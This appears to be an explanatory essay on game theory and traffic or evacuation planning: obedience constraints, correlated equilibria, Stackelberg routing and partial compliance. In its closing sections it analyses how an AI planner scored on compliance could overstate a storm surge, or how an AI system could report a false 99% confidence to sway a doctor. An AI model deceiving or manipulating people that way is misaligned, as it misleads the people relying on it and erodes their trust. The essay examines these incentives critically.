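*Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (Myerson, 1982) puts both limits into one model. Each person privately reports what they know, the planner privately recommends an action to each, and people then do as they like. The plan is incentive compatible if nobody gains by lying, disobeying or both, as long as everyone else is honest and obedient. The planner has to check the combination separately, because some lies benefit the liar only if they then disobey. For example, a floodgate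 owner might overstate the cost of closing the gate to get more compensation, and then leave it open.

Getting people to report honestly usually means giving something up. Suppose an early departure slot is worth 10 to a household with a frail member and 3 to any other. If the city gives early slots to everyone who claims frailty, everyone will claim it. If a claim requires a medical check that means a loss of 5 in time and trouble for any household, only households with a frail member will apply, but they will lose half their benefit proving their need. A fee would waste less, since the city keeps the money, but it would partly allocate slots by wealth.

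Myerson proved that a planner loses nothing by considering only plans of this simple form, a result called the revelation principle. Suppose a long process of hearings and negotiations would lead people to act in a certain way. The planner could instead collect the same information in confidence and recommend to each person the action they would have ended up taking. People would have no more reason to act differently than they had in the original process. *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) describes how the principle covers both hidden information and hidden actions. A city doesn't have to run its evacuation by confidential questionnaire to benefit from this result, because researchers find the best simple plan first and then "translate back" to a more realistic one (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007).

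### The obedience constraint

Suppose the planner already knows everything relevant, so that only obedience is in doubt. It draws a combination of actions, one for each person, from a probability distribution p that everyone knows. It tells person i only their own action, aᵢ. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions it recommends to everyone else, and uᵢ for how good the result is for person i. The obedience constraint is that, for every person i, every action aᵢ the planner might recommend and every alternative bᵢ,

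Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over all the possible a₋ᵢ. The left side measures the result of obeying and the right side the result of doing bᵢ instead. Both use the same probabilities because a recommendation is also a clue about what the planner has told everyone else.

A distribution that meets this constraint for everyone is a correlated equilibrium. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in a 1974 paper, which Forges and Ray (2024) review in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) give an everyday example in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*. A driver facing a red light can infer that the other driver has a green one and will go, so she prefers to stop.

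Suppose two drivers, A and B, approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can yield or go. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver should go if the other driver is more than two-thirds likely to yield, and yield if that chance is lower. Without advice, in the only equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, each yields two-thirds of the time. Their average payoff is 4.67 each, and they crash one time in nine.

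A mediator can do better by picking one of the three outcomes without a crash at random, with equal probability, and telling each driver only their own part. A driver who hears "yield" knows the other is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "go". Obeying then averages (6 + 2)/2 = 4, while going averages (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A driver who hears "go" knows the other has heard "yield", so going gives 7 and yielding gives 6. Both drivers do best by obeying, and they average 5 each.

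This reasoning assumes that the other driver obeys. Suppose that a share ε of drivers who hear "yield" go anyway. A driver who hears "go" now gets 7(1 − ε) on average by going and 6(1 − ε) + 2ε by yielding, so going is at least as good as yielding only if ε is at most 1/3. Above that, even a driver who would have followed the advice if others did is better off ignoring it. If drivers who hear "go" all start yielding, drivers who hear "yield" have a reason to go, and the advice no longer coordinates them.

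The advice stops being useful long before that. If everyone else obeys, the average result is (1 − ε)(5 + ε), which falls below the 4.67 drivers would average without advice once ε passes about 8%. Between 8% and 33%, each driver still does best by following the advice, even though it leaves them worse off on average. A planner therefore can't assume that its advice helps just because it satisfies the obedience constraint.

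The mediator could also raise the average to 5.25 by drawing "both yield" half the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time. But a driver who hears "yield" would then get 4.67 whether she obeyed or not, so even slight doubt or irritation could lead her to go. If the three outcomes are equally likely, she loses 0.5 by disobeying. When the drivers are human, that margin seems worth lowering the average by 0.25.

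Human planners seem to find it hard to recommend only what others will follow when a different plan is more attractive. Anufriev and colleagues asked people to design recommendations for robots that obeyed only when it was to their advantage. In two games like the one at the bridge, over 90% found advice that the robots would follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each always does better by defecting. There, only 37% recommended defecting, the best advice that the robots would follow. Many of the others kept recommending cooperation.

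### What people know

At the bridge, the mediator's advice works because neither driver sees the whole draw. If both could see it, then whenever the draw was for both to yield, each would see a chance to gain by going, so the advice would be useless a third of the time. If they played as they would without a mediator at those times, their average would fall from 5 to about 4.6, slightly worse than with no mediator.

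Information design means choosing what people learn in order to influence what they do. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (Meigs, Parise and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a planner that needs someone to test a road in unknown condition. Suppose ten drivers travel on two successive days, and a safe road always takes 30 minutes. The travel time on a second road is 7 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it if the road is clear, and 63 minutes multiplied by that number if it is partly blocked. The two conditions are equally likely, so the first driver to try the second road expects to take 35 minutes, 5 more than on the safe road.

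If the planner announces a clear road to everyone, four drivers will use it on the second day and take 28 minutes each. The tester then gains only 2 minutes if the road is clear, which doesn't make up for the 5 minutes she initially loses by testing it, so she won't test it. If the planner tells just one other driver, the two of them take 14 minutes each. The tester then has a 50% chance of gaining 16 minutes, which is worth the initial loss. The group also saves more when the road is clear, 32 minutes in total instead of 8.

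Secrecy fails when people tell each other what the planner told them, which two drivers with phones can do in seconds. People can also learn by watching. In the longer version of Meigs and colleagues' model, drivers on the safe road notice when many others switch, so the planner has to allow for what they will infer a day later. As a compromise, the planner can send the same message to a whole group. In Zhang (2022), *Incentive Design for Large Congestion Games*, the planner chooses the size of these groups along with the messages. Secrecy also puts trust at risk. Eight of the ten drivers never hear that the second road is clear. They might accept this if the planner rotated who benefits, but probably not if they found out by accident.

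### Payments and commitments

Money can make people follow advice that they would otherwise reject. At the bridge, a reward of slightly more than 1 for yielding would make it worthwhile for both drivers to yield every time, which is worth 6 to each before the reward. A fine of the same size for going would have the same effect and would cost nothing to run if everyone obeyed. (Fines can shade into coercion, which has its own problems.)

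Both need someone to check what the drivers did. If the planner catches only one offender in ten, the fine has to be above 10 to deter a driver who would gain 1. People also have to be able to pay the fine, or it won't deter them.

Rewards go to always-takers as well as to people whose behaviour they change. Suppose 58% of households would leave under an evacuation order alone, and a payment of $200 would raise this to 70%. The city would pay 70 households in every hundred, but only 12 of them would leave because of the payment, so each extra household would cost about $1,170. That may be a good price for getting a family out of a flood zone. But a free bus would probably waste less money, because most people with cars won't take it. The city therefore doesn't have to ask who needs help.

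A planner can also ask people to commit before they know what it will recommend. In one game that Forges and Ray describe, two players who choose freely get 3 each, and no advice they would follow can improve on this. If both instead sign up to a plan before it is drawn at random from three, they average 4 each, while a player who stays out gets at most 2.67. Afterwards, some players will wish they hadn't signed up, so the plan works only if they can't back out. A city could take a deposit for a seat on a bus, but it is hard to see how it could hold a family to a promise to leave home.

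### What people believe about others

When a recommendation is worth following only if others follow it, people need to trust that they will. *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2006) reports an experiment with a game like the one at the bridge. People were reluctant to follow some of the advice, but they followed it when they played against robots that always obeyed. This might have been because they didn't mind taking advantage of a robot, so in another version a human received the robot's earnings. People still followed the advice, which suggests that they had been reluctant because they doubted what the other person would do.

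A city can reduce such doubts cheaply by publishing how many people comply, but this works only if enough of them do. At the bridge, other drivers would still have a reason to obey if they learned that 20% of those who hear "yield" go anyway, but not if they learned that 40% do. If a planner exaggerated compliance, drivers would find out at the bridge and have less reason to believe the next figure.

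Even when everyone trusts the mediator, following its advice isn't the only stable result. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) point out in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* that ignoring the advice is always an equilibrium too. Stopping at a traffic light is pointless if nobody else pays attention to it. A new adviser may therefore need a period in which people can see others following it, or it may need to start with groups that already trust each other.

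### People who don't respond to incentives

Some people won't respond to any of this, perhaps because they care about something the planner hasn't thought of. Kfir Eliaz's *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (2002) examines what a planner can still achieve when up to k of n people are faulty, meaning they might do anything. Neither the planner nor the other people know who is faulty.

Eliaz requires each person who isn't faulty to have an action that is best for them whoever is faulty and whatever the faulty people do, provided that the other non-faulty people play their part. The outcome must also be one the planner would accept, even if up to k people are faulty. Suppose a planner asks seven flood wardens, all of whom can see the river, which of two bridges is still safe. Two faulty wardens can't mislead the planner if it acts on the majority's answer, but one can stop it from acting if it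 waits for all seven to agree.

Eliaz shows that mechanisms of this kind exist for a broad class of goals. The main limits are that faulty people must be a minority and everyone else must know the relevant facts, as the wardens do. The designer must also choose k in advance, so a mechanism built for two faulty wardens doesn't help when 40% of a city stays at home.

People may also disobey together. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern's *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006) defines an equilibrium as k-resilient if no group of up to k people can benefit any of its members by changing their actions together. It is t-immune if up to t people can do anything without leaving those who follow the plan worse off than under full compliance. A (k, t)-robust equilibrium protects against both kinds of deviation at once. An ordinary equilibrium guarantees only that nobody gains by switching alone,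 so it is 1-resilient, but a single person who deviates can still leave the others worse off.

Suppose the two floodgate owners share the flood damage equally. If both close their gates, each gains $0.5 million after paying for the closure, and an owner who closes alone loses $1 million. Closing both gates is an equilibrium, and it is 2-resilient because the owners can't do better by any joint change. But it isn't 1-immune, because one owner who carelessly leaves a gate open can make the other $1.5 million worse off than if both had closed.

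The city could promise to compensate any owner who closes alone. A payment of $1 million would leave that owner no worse off than with no plan, and $1.5 million would make the plan 1-immune. Anything above $1.5 million would make the plan no longer resilient, because the owners could agree that one would stay open while the other closed and collected the payment. The promise costs the city nothing if both close. To set the payment correctly, though, the city has to know the true cost of closing, which the owners have a reason to exaggerate.

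Many situations have no plan this strong. At the bridge, a driver who meets someone who always goes can get at most 2, by yielding. In every equilibrium, at least one driver expects more than 2, so no equilibrium is immune to even one person who always goes. Abraham and colleagues also show that a group can replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages among themselves, but their general method needs more than 3(k + t) members. Ten people could use it to guard against a coalition of two and one person who might do anything, but two floodgate owners are too few to use it at all.

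### Obedience in the laboratory

Duffy and Feltovich tested the obedience constraint on 192 people, mostly students, who played for money in a game like the one at the bridge. Each played 20 rounds with private recommendations and 20 without, against changing partners. The researchers told participants how the computer drew the recommendations and that they could ignore them. Each group of participants received one of four kinds of advice. The fourth column shows how often people's choices would have matched the advice if they had ignored it and played the equilibrium in which both players randomise.

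| Advice | Meets the obedience constraint? | Points each if everyone obeys | Match if ignored | Actually followed | Points actually earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three non-crash outcomes, equally likely | Yes | 6.33 | 53% | 73% | 5.44 |
| One yields and one goes, by coin toss | Yes | 6.00 | 50% | 67% | 5.65 |
| Both yield, 80% of the time | No | 6.80 | 58% | 60% | 5.35 |
| Includes some crashes | Yes | 4.80 | 48% | 54% | 5.18 |
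| None | – | – | – | – | 5.39 |

The advice that offered the most points did not meet the obedience constraint, and people followed it barely more often than chance would predict. By the last five rounds, they followed it only 51% of the time. The advice that included crashes met the constraint, but people mostly ignored it. People seem to want advice that is in their own interest and better than what they could manage without it.

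Even the best-followed advice hardly raised earnings. People followed it 73% of the time and earned 5.44 points a round, compared with 5.39 without advice and 6.33 under full obedience. The differences in earnings between the four kinds of advice could be due to chance. In a game where one person's lapse causes a crash, advice can do almost no good even when people usually follow it. This fits the calculation for the bridge, where a few disobedient drivers cancel the whole benefit.

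People may be more likely to follow a recommendation when the consequences of disobeying are clearer. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) compared public advice, from which each player could infer the other's instruction, with private advice, from which they sometimes couldn't. Players followed public advice 78% of the time and private advice 72%, a gap that could be chance. But they followed instructions to yield 88% of the time when the advice was public and 75% when it was private, which is unlikely to be chance. A player told to yield who knew that the other had been told to go stood to lose 9 points by disobeying, compared with an average of 3 for a player who wasn't sure.

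The highest rate comes from *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (Zhu and Savla, 2022), in which 33 students each chose among three routes 100 times. Travel times depended on road conditions that the students couldn't see. The computer recommended routes that met the obedience constraint and displayed a rating out of five, based on earlier reviews of its recommendations. Full obedience would have cut total travel cost by about 13% compared with no advice.

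Students followed about 87% of recommendations. Their compliance rose steeply with the rating, which typically started at 2.5 and had reached about 4.7 by the end of the last student's session. In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 33 students said they followed the advice whenever the rating was high enough, and their average threshold was about 4.2.

This is weak evidence about real drivers. Zhu and Savla told the students to follow advice in proportion to its rating, and paid them up to $10 extra for choosing as earlier students had. The review slider also defaulted to five, and most students left it there more than half the time. Each student played alone with simulated traffic, so one student's disobedience couldn't worsen traffic for another. The experiment does show that people will use a simple rating instead of working out their own best route, which is useful to a planner if the ratings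 are honest but risky if they aren't.

### When people also ask another AI

A household that receives the city's advice can now ask its own AI assistant for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) studied this in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* with 69 participants, who played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. Each participant made a first forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. The advice was a number that the researchers had fixed beforehand and presented as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI or a human expert.

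When participants saw both AIs' numbers, they blended the advice rather than choosing one adviser to follow. The weights in their final forecasts were about 0.35 for their own first forecast, 0.37 for the city's AI and 0.28 for the personal AI.

Suppose the best time for a household to leave is 2 p.m., and the household initially thinks so too, but its assistant recommends 6 p.m. With these weights, if the city recommends 2 p.m., the household leaves at about 3:07 p.m. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the city should counteract the assistant by recommending an earlier time. Recommending 10:58 a.m. would bring the departure back to 2 p.m. But if the household never consulted its assistant, it would then leave at about 12:26 p.m., more than an hour and a half too early.

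If half of such households consult an assistant and the city can't tell which, the city's best compromise in the model is to recommend about 12:58. The households that consult an assistant then leave at about 2:44, and the others leave at about 1:28. No single recommendation can get both groups out on time. The remaining error disappears if every household consults an assistant or none does, because the city then knows what to correct for.

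In the experiment, participants consulted the personal AI much less often when it took more effort. When they had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see its advice, they obtained it in 51% of rounds. With ten-character codes, they obtained it in 25%, partly because many tried and failed. Across all ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice and three always did. An average consultation rate therefore doesn't show that an outside assistant hardly reaches some people.

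Liu and Sinchaisri also tried a simple form of counteraction, in which the city's number was wrong by the same amount as the personal AI's but in the opposite direction. The average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the city's advice was unadjusted. The 95% confidence interval for this difference of about 5.5 runs from a 15.4 decrease in error to a 4.5 increase, so counteraction may not have helped. It also relied on the researchers knowing the right answer and on participants not knowing that anyone had shifted the advice.

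A real city would have trouble keeping that secret. A household that learns that the city says 1 p.m. when it means 2 p.m. has good reason to adjust every later message. A household that takes the message literally leaves at the wrong time. The city would probably do better to publish its reasons in a form an assistant can read, so that the assistant has less reason to say 6 p.m.

Openness helps less when the assistant is right that its user would gain by disobeying. A driver may not notice that the main road will be clear if everyone else takes the detour, but her assistant could quickly work it out. Assistants could also undo the secrecy that some plans need. If both drivers at the bridge ask the same assistant, it may know both of their instructions. If it uses both instructions when advising each driver, the mediator can no longer get both drivers to yield.

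## Directing a crowd when only a share of it obeys

A single disobedient driver can cause a crash at the one-lane bridge, but each driver makes very little difference on a busy road network. There, the share of drivers who follow the planner's advice matters most. Traffic theory gives unusually exact results for how much each additional compliant driver helps.

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Everyone in a town drives to the same place by one of two roads. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes an hour only when everyone is on it. Selfish drivers all choose the short road because it is never slower, and the average trip takes 1 hour. If half of them took the long road, the other half would need only half an hour, and the average would fall to 0.75 hours, the lowest possible.

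Suppose a share α of drivers, up to one half, accepts advice to take the long road. The average trip in hours is then

α + (1 − α)².

This is 0.8125 when α is 0.25 and 0.75 when α is 0.5, so compliance by a quarter of the drivers achieves three-quarters of the possible saving. The first driver to comply still has an hour-long trip, and she saves the other drivers a total of one hour. The overall saving from each additional complier falls to half an hour once a quarter of drivers comply, and to zero once half do. Unlike the floodgate plan, this plan does no harm at low compliance.

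At the optimum, though, the compliers spend an hour on the road and everyone else spends half an hour. The compliers are no worse off than before the plan, but each would save 30 minutes by abandoning it. If more than half of drivers are willing to comply, the planner can have them take turns on the long road. With three-quarters willing, each complier takes it two days in three and averages 50 minutes.

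### What partial control can guarantee

In Stackelberg routing, a planner directs a fixed share α of the traffic, and everyone else then takes whichever route is fastest for them. The usual measure of success is the ratio of total travel time to the lowest possible total. Without a planner, the worst such ratio is called the price of anarchy. It is 4/3 in Pigou's example, and it is no higher in any network where travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010, *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*).

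Many real roads flow freely until they are nearly full and then jam. If Pigou's short road takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, selfish drivers still need an hour, but the best possible average is about 17 minutes. Persuading 10% of drivers to take the long road cuts the average to about 25 minutes.

The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden proved a general guarantee for parallel roads, which are separate roads between the same two places. His method, largest latency first, works out the best pattern for all the traffic, then assigns the compliers to the slowest routes in that pattern, filling each before moving to the next. If α is the share of traffic that complies, total travel time is at most 1/α times the best possible, however steeply delays rise with traffic, and at most 4/(3 + α) times if they rise in a straight line. These are worst-case limits. At 10% compliance, the 1/α limit is ten times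 the best possible total, while the ratio in the example above is about 1.5.

In *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*, Swamy proved a similar guarantee of 1 + 1/α for networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. But Bonifaci and colleagues proved that for road networks in general, no strategy has a guarantee that depends on α alone. Even if a planner directs 99% of traffic, there is a network on which its best strategy leaves total travel time at a thousand times the minimum. Their proof uses many groups of drivers, arranged so that the selfish drivers in any group delay others on a route that would otherwise take no time. The planner can't fully control every group, so the delays add up as the number of groups grows.

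Such networks have to be very large. Bonifaci and colleagues also show that, on any network where a share α of drivers complies, a planner can keep total travel time at or below what full control would achieve with 1 + √(1 − α) times as much traffic. If half of drivers comply, total travel time can be kept at or below what full control would achieve with 71% more cars.

A planner should calculate the compliance target for its own roads, because a target from one city can't safely be applied to another. Finding the best use of a given share of compliers is NP-hard even on parallel roads, but checking whether a share is large enough to reach the optimum is fast. *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (Sharon, Albert and colleagues, 2017) applies this check to models of six real networks.

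| Network | Share who must comply to reach the optimum | Saving in total travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 13% | 3.8% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 20% | 3.0% |
| Anaheim | 20% | 1.8% |
| Chicago (simplified) | 27% | 2.3% |
| Philadelphia | 50% | 3.4% |
| Chicago region | 53% | 5.1% |

Larger networks tended to need more compliers. The shares are minimums that hold only if the compliers are making the trips where they are most useful, so a random 13% of Sioux Falls drivers would probably not be enough.

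In the Chicago region, full control would take only about 75 seconds off an average trip of 25 minutes, and a city might reasonably decide that this doesn't justify asking half its drivers to comply. Guidance can save much more time in an evacuation. In Guo and colleagues' simulation of a blocked highway, it cut total travel time by almost 90%.

### Why obedient advice can't improve a familiar commute

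Stackelberg routing assumes that compliers will obey. Advice that satisfies the obedience constraint, so that nobody gains by ignoring it, doesn't need that assumption, but it is useless in Pigou's example. Anyone told to take the long road can infer that other drivers have been told the same, so the short road must take less than an hour and she should take it instead. Choosing different drivers at random each day doesn't help, because the same reasoning applies to whoever is chosen.

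Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games*. It applies when there are very many drivers who know the road conditions, each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, and more traffic never makes a road faster. Any advice they would all obey then produces a random mixture of the traffic patterns that selfish drivers could reach without advice. All of those patterns have the same total travel time, so the advice does not reduce it.

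The result doesn't cover small groups like the two drivers at the bridge. It can also fail where a place can be too empty as well as too full. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a bar that people like best when half the town is there. Each person gets a penalty of 1 for staying at home. The penalty for going out is 2 if the bar is empty or the whole town turns up, and 0 if half the town does. Without advice, the average penalty is 1 in every equilibrium. It falls to 2/3 if a mediator sends half the town to the bar with probability two-thirds and otherwise sends nobody. Nobody gains by disobeying, because a person told to stay at home can't tell whether half the town will be at the bar or nobody will.

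The most important exception for traffic is a planner that knows something drivers don't. Suppose Pigou's long road takes 30 minutes on half of days and 90 minutes on the others, and only the planner knows which. Without advice, everyone takes the short road, and the trip takes 60 minutes. With advice, the planner can send half of drivers down the long road on its good days, when both roads then take 30 minutes, and nobody down it on its bad days. Everyone has reason to obey, and the average trip falls from 60 minutes to 45. Full control would cut it only a little further, to about 41.

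If only 30% of drivers received this advice, the average would be about 49 minutes. In *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*, Zhu and Savla (2020) identify a class of private recommendations for parallel roads under which the lowest achievable total travel time never rises as more drivers take part. But they note that participants' trips can get longer if the planner keeps the same policy while more people join. A navigation service may therefore need to revise its advice as more drivers use it.

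### Steering drivers who are still learning

Drivers' learning from experience doesn't necessarily help the planner. Koessler and colleagues show that drivers' average travel time approaches what it would be if everyone chose routes selfishly, provided their average regret, measured against always taking the best single route, shrinks to zero over time.

In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) reply that Google Maps and Waze clearly influence traffic, which they couldn't do if obedient advice changed nothing. This is a weak objection to the theorem, since those apps mainly tell drivers about conditions they didn't know. But the paper also simulates a network whose conditions never change, and finds that a planner can still steer drivers who learn by trial and error.

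The study used the network from Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road slows everyone down. Drivers choose between two routes, each with one stretch that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it. A shortcut that takes no time lets them use both variable stretches instead. If drivers ignore the shortcut and split evenly, every trip takes 1.5 hours. But a single driver could then cut the trip to 1 hour by taking the shortcut, so selfish drivers all end up taking it, and every trip takes 2 hours.

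The simulation had 100 to 900 drivers, each making 10,000 trips. Before each trip, the planner showed each driver a signal with no fixed meaning, such as a colour. The drivers used Q-learning and kept a separate estimate of each route's value for each colour. For each driver, the planner looked for a colour that would lead her to take the intended route. If she preferred the shortcut whatever the colour, the planner chose a colour that would make her lower her estimate of the shortcut's value after the trip.

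Travel times were very close to the optimum with 93 colours, but about the same as without advice when there were only three. More colours help because the planner is more likely to find one that works. If each colour has a 5% chance of leading a driver to a particular route, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three colours and 99% with 93.

I would not expect this to work nearly as well outside the simulation.

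The planner could read every driver's estimates. It had to keep changing the signals, because a constant signal has the same effect as none. The drivers explored less and less. At the optimum, any of them could save half an hour a trip by taking the shortcut, so the steering lasts only until they notice. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that recommendations can't steer no-regret learners, and Koessler and colleagues' result supports this for networks like this one.

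When the signals were route recommendations, the planner that produced the shortest trips often recommended a route it predicted the driver had learned not to take. Carissimo and colleagues call such advice manipulative and describe a trade-off between travel time and trust. Steering drivers also takes thousands of trips, so it is of little use for an evacuation, which most households face too rarely to learn from.

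### Keeping the drivers who comply

In *Weighted Stackelberg Algorithms for Road Traffic Optimization*, a study from Google, Chandrashekharapuram, Fawcett and Sinop (2021) point out that users of a navigation platform will stop following advice that is systematically poor, and that largest latency first sends them down the slowest roads. They propose that the platform multiply other drivers' delays by a weight β below 1, so that they count for less.

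Pigou's original roads show what this costs. Suppose half of drivers use the platform.

| Weight on other drivers' time (β) | Users sent down the long road | Users' average trip | Other drivers' trip | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 0.5 | 75% | 54.4 minutes | 37.5 minutes | 45.9 minutes |
| 0 | 50% | 52.5 minutes | 45 minutes | 48.8 minutes |

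Halving the weight saves users more than five minutes each and adds less than one minute to the overall average. This looks worthwhile for a platform that would otherwise lose its users. But even with a weight of zero, users have longer trips than everyone else, so they still have some reason to leave. In Chandrashekharapuram and colleagues' simulations on real road networks, such strategies improved trips for both users and non-users.

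*TASR* (Brown, Nadendla and Das, 2024) models each group of drivers as accepting a recommendation with a probability equal to its trust in the planner. That trust then rises or falls by a fixed amount, depending on how the trip compared with the route the group would have chosen itself. The planner accounts for each group's trust when it assigns routes.

In simulations on a small part of the Sioux Falls network, the new planner cut travel time by less than 0.2% compared with the next-best method. On the Sydney network, it cut travel time by 10–12%. Part of the Sydney gain may come from how Brown and colleagues adapted the rival methods, which treated groups with at least 50% trust as fully compliant and all others as not compliant at all. In heavy traffic on the small network, trust in the new planner took about 23 trips to reach 100%, longer than for any of the four rivals.

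How long trust lasts probably depends on what drivers compare their trips with. In Pigou's town, a driver who follows the advice loses nothing compared with the hour she used to spend on the short road, and she gains if the planner rotates the burden among enough drivers. Compared with a neighbour who ignores the advice, she loses half an hour every time she takes the long road. A planner that rotates the burden should therefore show people the rota and their own average trip time over a month.

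### Several planners on one road network

When several navigation services share the same roads, each has reason to put its own users first. Wang and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games*, studied this on a Braess network where each road with a fixed travel time takes 0.75 hours. The best possible average trip is 1.25 hours, and drivers who each chose their own fastest route would average 1.5 hours. The services have equal numbers of users, who follow a recommendation unless they expect to save more than a set amount of time by ignoring it.

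If drivers tolerate a loss of only 0.05 hours (three minutes), the average trip takes about 1.43 hours regardless of the number of planners. If they tolerate 0.25 hours, one or two planners bring the average close to the optimum, but it is still 1.32 hours with four planners and 1.39 with eight. These gaps remain even when drivers will accept any recommendation.

In this case, even if every driver obeys, a planner with an eighth of the drivers considers only about an eighth of the delay that each of its users causes, so it sends too many of them through the shortcut. With a hundred planners, the calculation gives an average of about 1.49 hours, almost as bad as no advice.

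Wang and Anastasopoulos stress that this is one example, not a general law. They also cite research in which planners who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain efficient traffic, because each can respond if another sends too many cars down a shared road. For an evacuation, the example is a reason to have every navigation service pass on a single plan. The drawback is that a mistake in that plan would affect everyone at once, the same risk the thousand towns faced with their shared adviser.

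### When disobedience helps

If an app sends every driver down the same fast road, the road jams, and some disobedience makes traffic better. Suppose two identical roads each take 1 + x hours, and an app with old data sends everyone down one of them. Every trip takes 2 hours. If a share d of drivers ignores the app and takes the other road, the average trip takes

1 + (1 − d)² + d²

hours. With 20% disobedience this is 1.68 hours, and with 50% it is 1.5, the best possible.

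Carissimo and colleagues simulated 100 drivers who learned from experience on a pair of roads like this. The drivers all started with the same beliefs, so they took the same road, found it jammed and switched together on the next trip. Without advice that changed between trips, only their occasional random choices separated them. A planner did much better by sending everyone down one road once, then splitting them evenly and keeping the split.

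Once the advice divides drivers evenly, disobedience no longer helps. Random disobedience does little harm, because about as many drivers switch in one direction as in the other. It does more harm when drivers switch in the same direction. If a fifth of all drivers leave their assigned road for the same alternative, that road carries 70% of the traffic and the average trip rises from 1.5 hours to 1.58. An evacuation planner should therefore expect longer delays when drivers follow a rumour that the coast road is clear than when the same number miss a turn at random.

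## Refusal, and the incentive to pressure people into complying

Disobedience helped drivers when an app sent them all down the same road, because the advice was bad. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that extra compliance never makes the result worse if the planner always gives the best advice for the current compliance level. They take this to suggest that trying to raise compliance is always beneficial. A planner that can influence compliance therefore has a reason to raise it by any means its objective doesn't penalise.

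Suppose the coastal city orders 10,000 people to leave. An accurate message would get 60% of them out, and a message that doubled the forecast height of the storm surge would get 75% out. A planner whose score is the number of people who leave will choose the false message, because it gets 1,500 more people out. Residents who later learn the true forecast may trust the next order less. If compliance fell to 45% in the next storm, the lie would not have increased the total number of people who left over the two storms. But a planner that gets a separate score for each storm would ignore that drop in compliance, and a planner with a long-run score would still have a reason to lie whenever residents were unlikely to find out.

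The theorem also assumes that the planner's model and goals are right. If they aren't, as with the car-parts tool on products with growing sales, talking people out of their objections can make the result worse.

### Ways to raise compliance

| Means | What the city might do |
|---|---|
| Explaining | Show households the forecast and the reasons for their route |
| Easing the burden | Send buses and open shelters that accept pets |
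| Paying | Give $200 to each household that leaves |
| Selective framing | Describe the worst flood on record and leave out the forecast's uncertainty |
| Deception | Overstate the height of the surge |
| Coercion | Fine people who stay, or remove them by force |

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by how each works. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves them free to weigh these. Manipulation gets around their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately creates false beliefs, while coercion takes options away. By this test, a message can be manipulative even if its advice is good.

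Selective framing is the hardest to classify, because every message leaves something out. One useful test is whether households would object if they knew what the planner had omitted and why. They probably wouldn't mind if it left out the wind speed to save space, but they would object if it didn't mention that their street has never flooded because knowing this might encourage them to stay.

Researchers are already optimising how AI systems present advice. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose answers depend on that presentation. For each case, the method chooses whether to consult a person, what to show them (such as a confidence score or a warning), and how to combine their answer with the AI's. It learns from past interactions which presentation gives the best final answers, without needing a theory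 of why people respond as they do. On three tasks, one of which used radiologists' decisions, it matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with.

Their objective penalizes errors and consulting someone, but not misleading presentations, so honesty depends on which presentations the designers allow. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a doctor 70%. Suppose also that she adopts the AI's answer in 60% of cases if it reports its true confidence of 80%, and in 90% if it reports 99%. If her choice is unrelated to which of them is right, the false score raises accuracy from 76% to 79%, so a system free to report either score would report the false one. But if she overrules the AI mostly when she is right and it is wrong, the false score could lower accuracy.

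### How well AI systems persuade

AI systems are very good at changing people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 experimental text conversations in which an AI or a human tried to persuade someone. On UK policy questions, AI moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, and could win cash prizes. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

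The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This makes explaining harder to distinguish from applying pressure. A planner that answers every doubt with 300 words of facts may be explaining itself, but few people could check those facts while packing a car.

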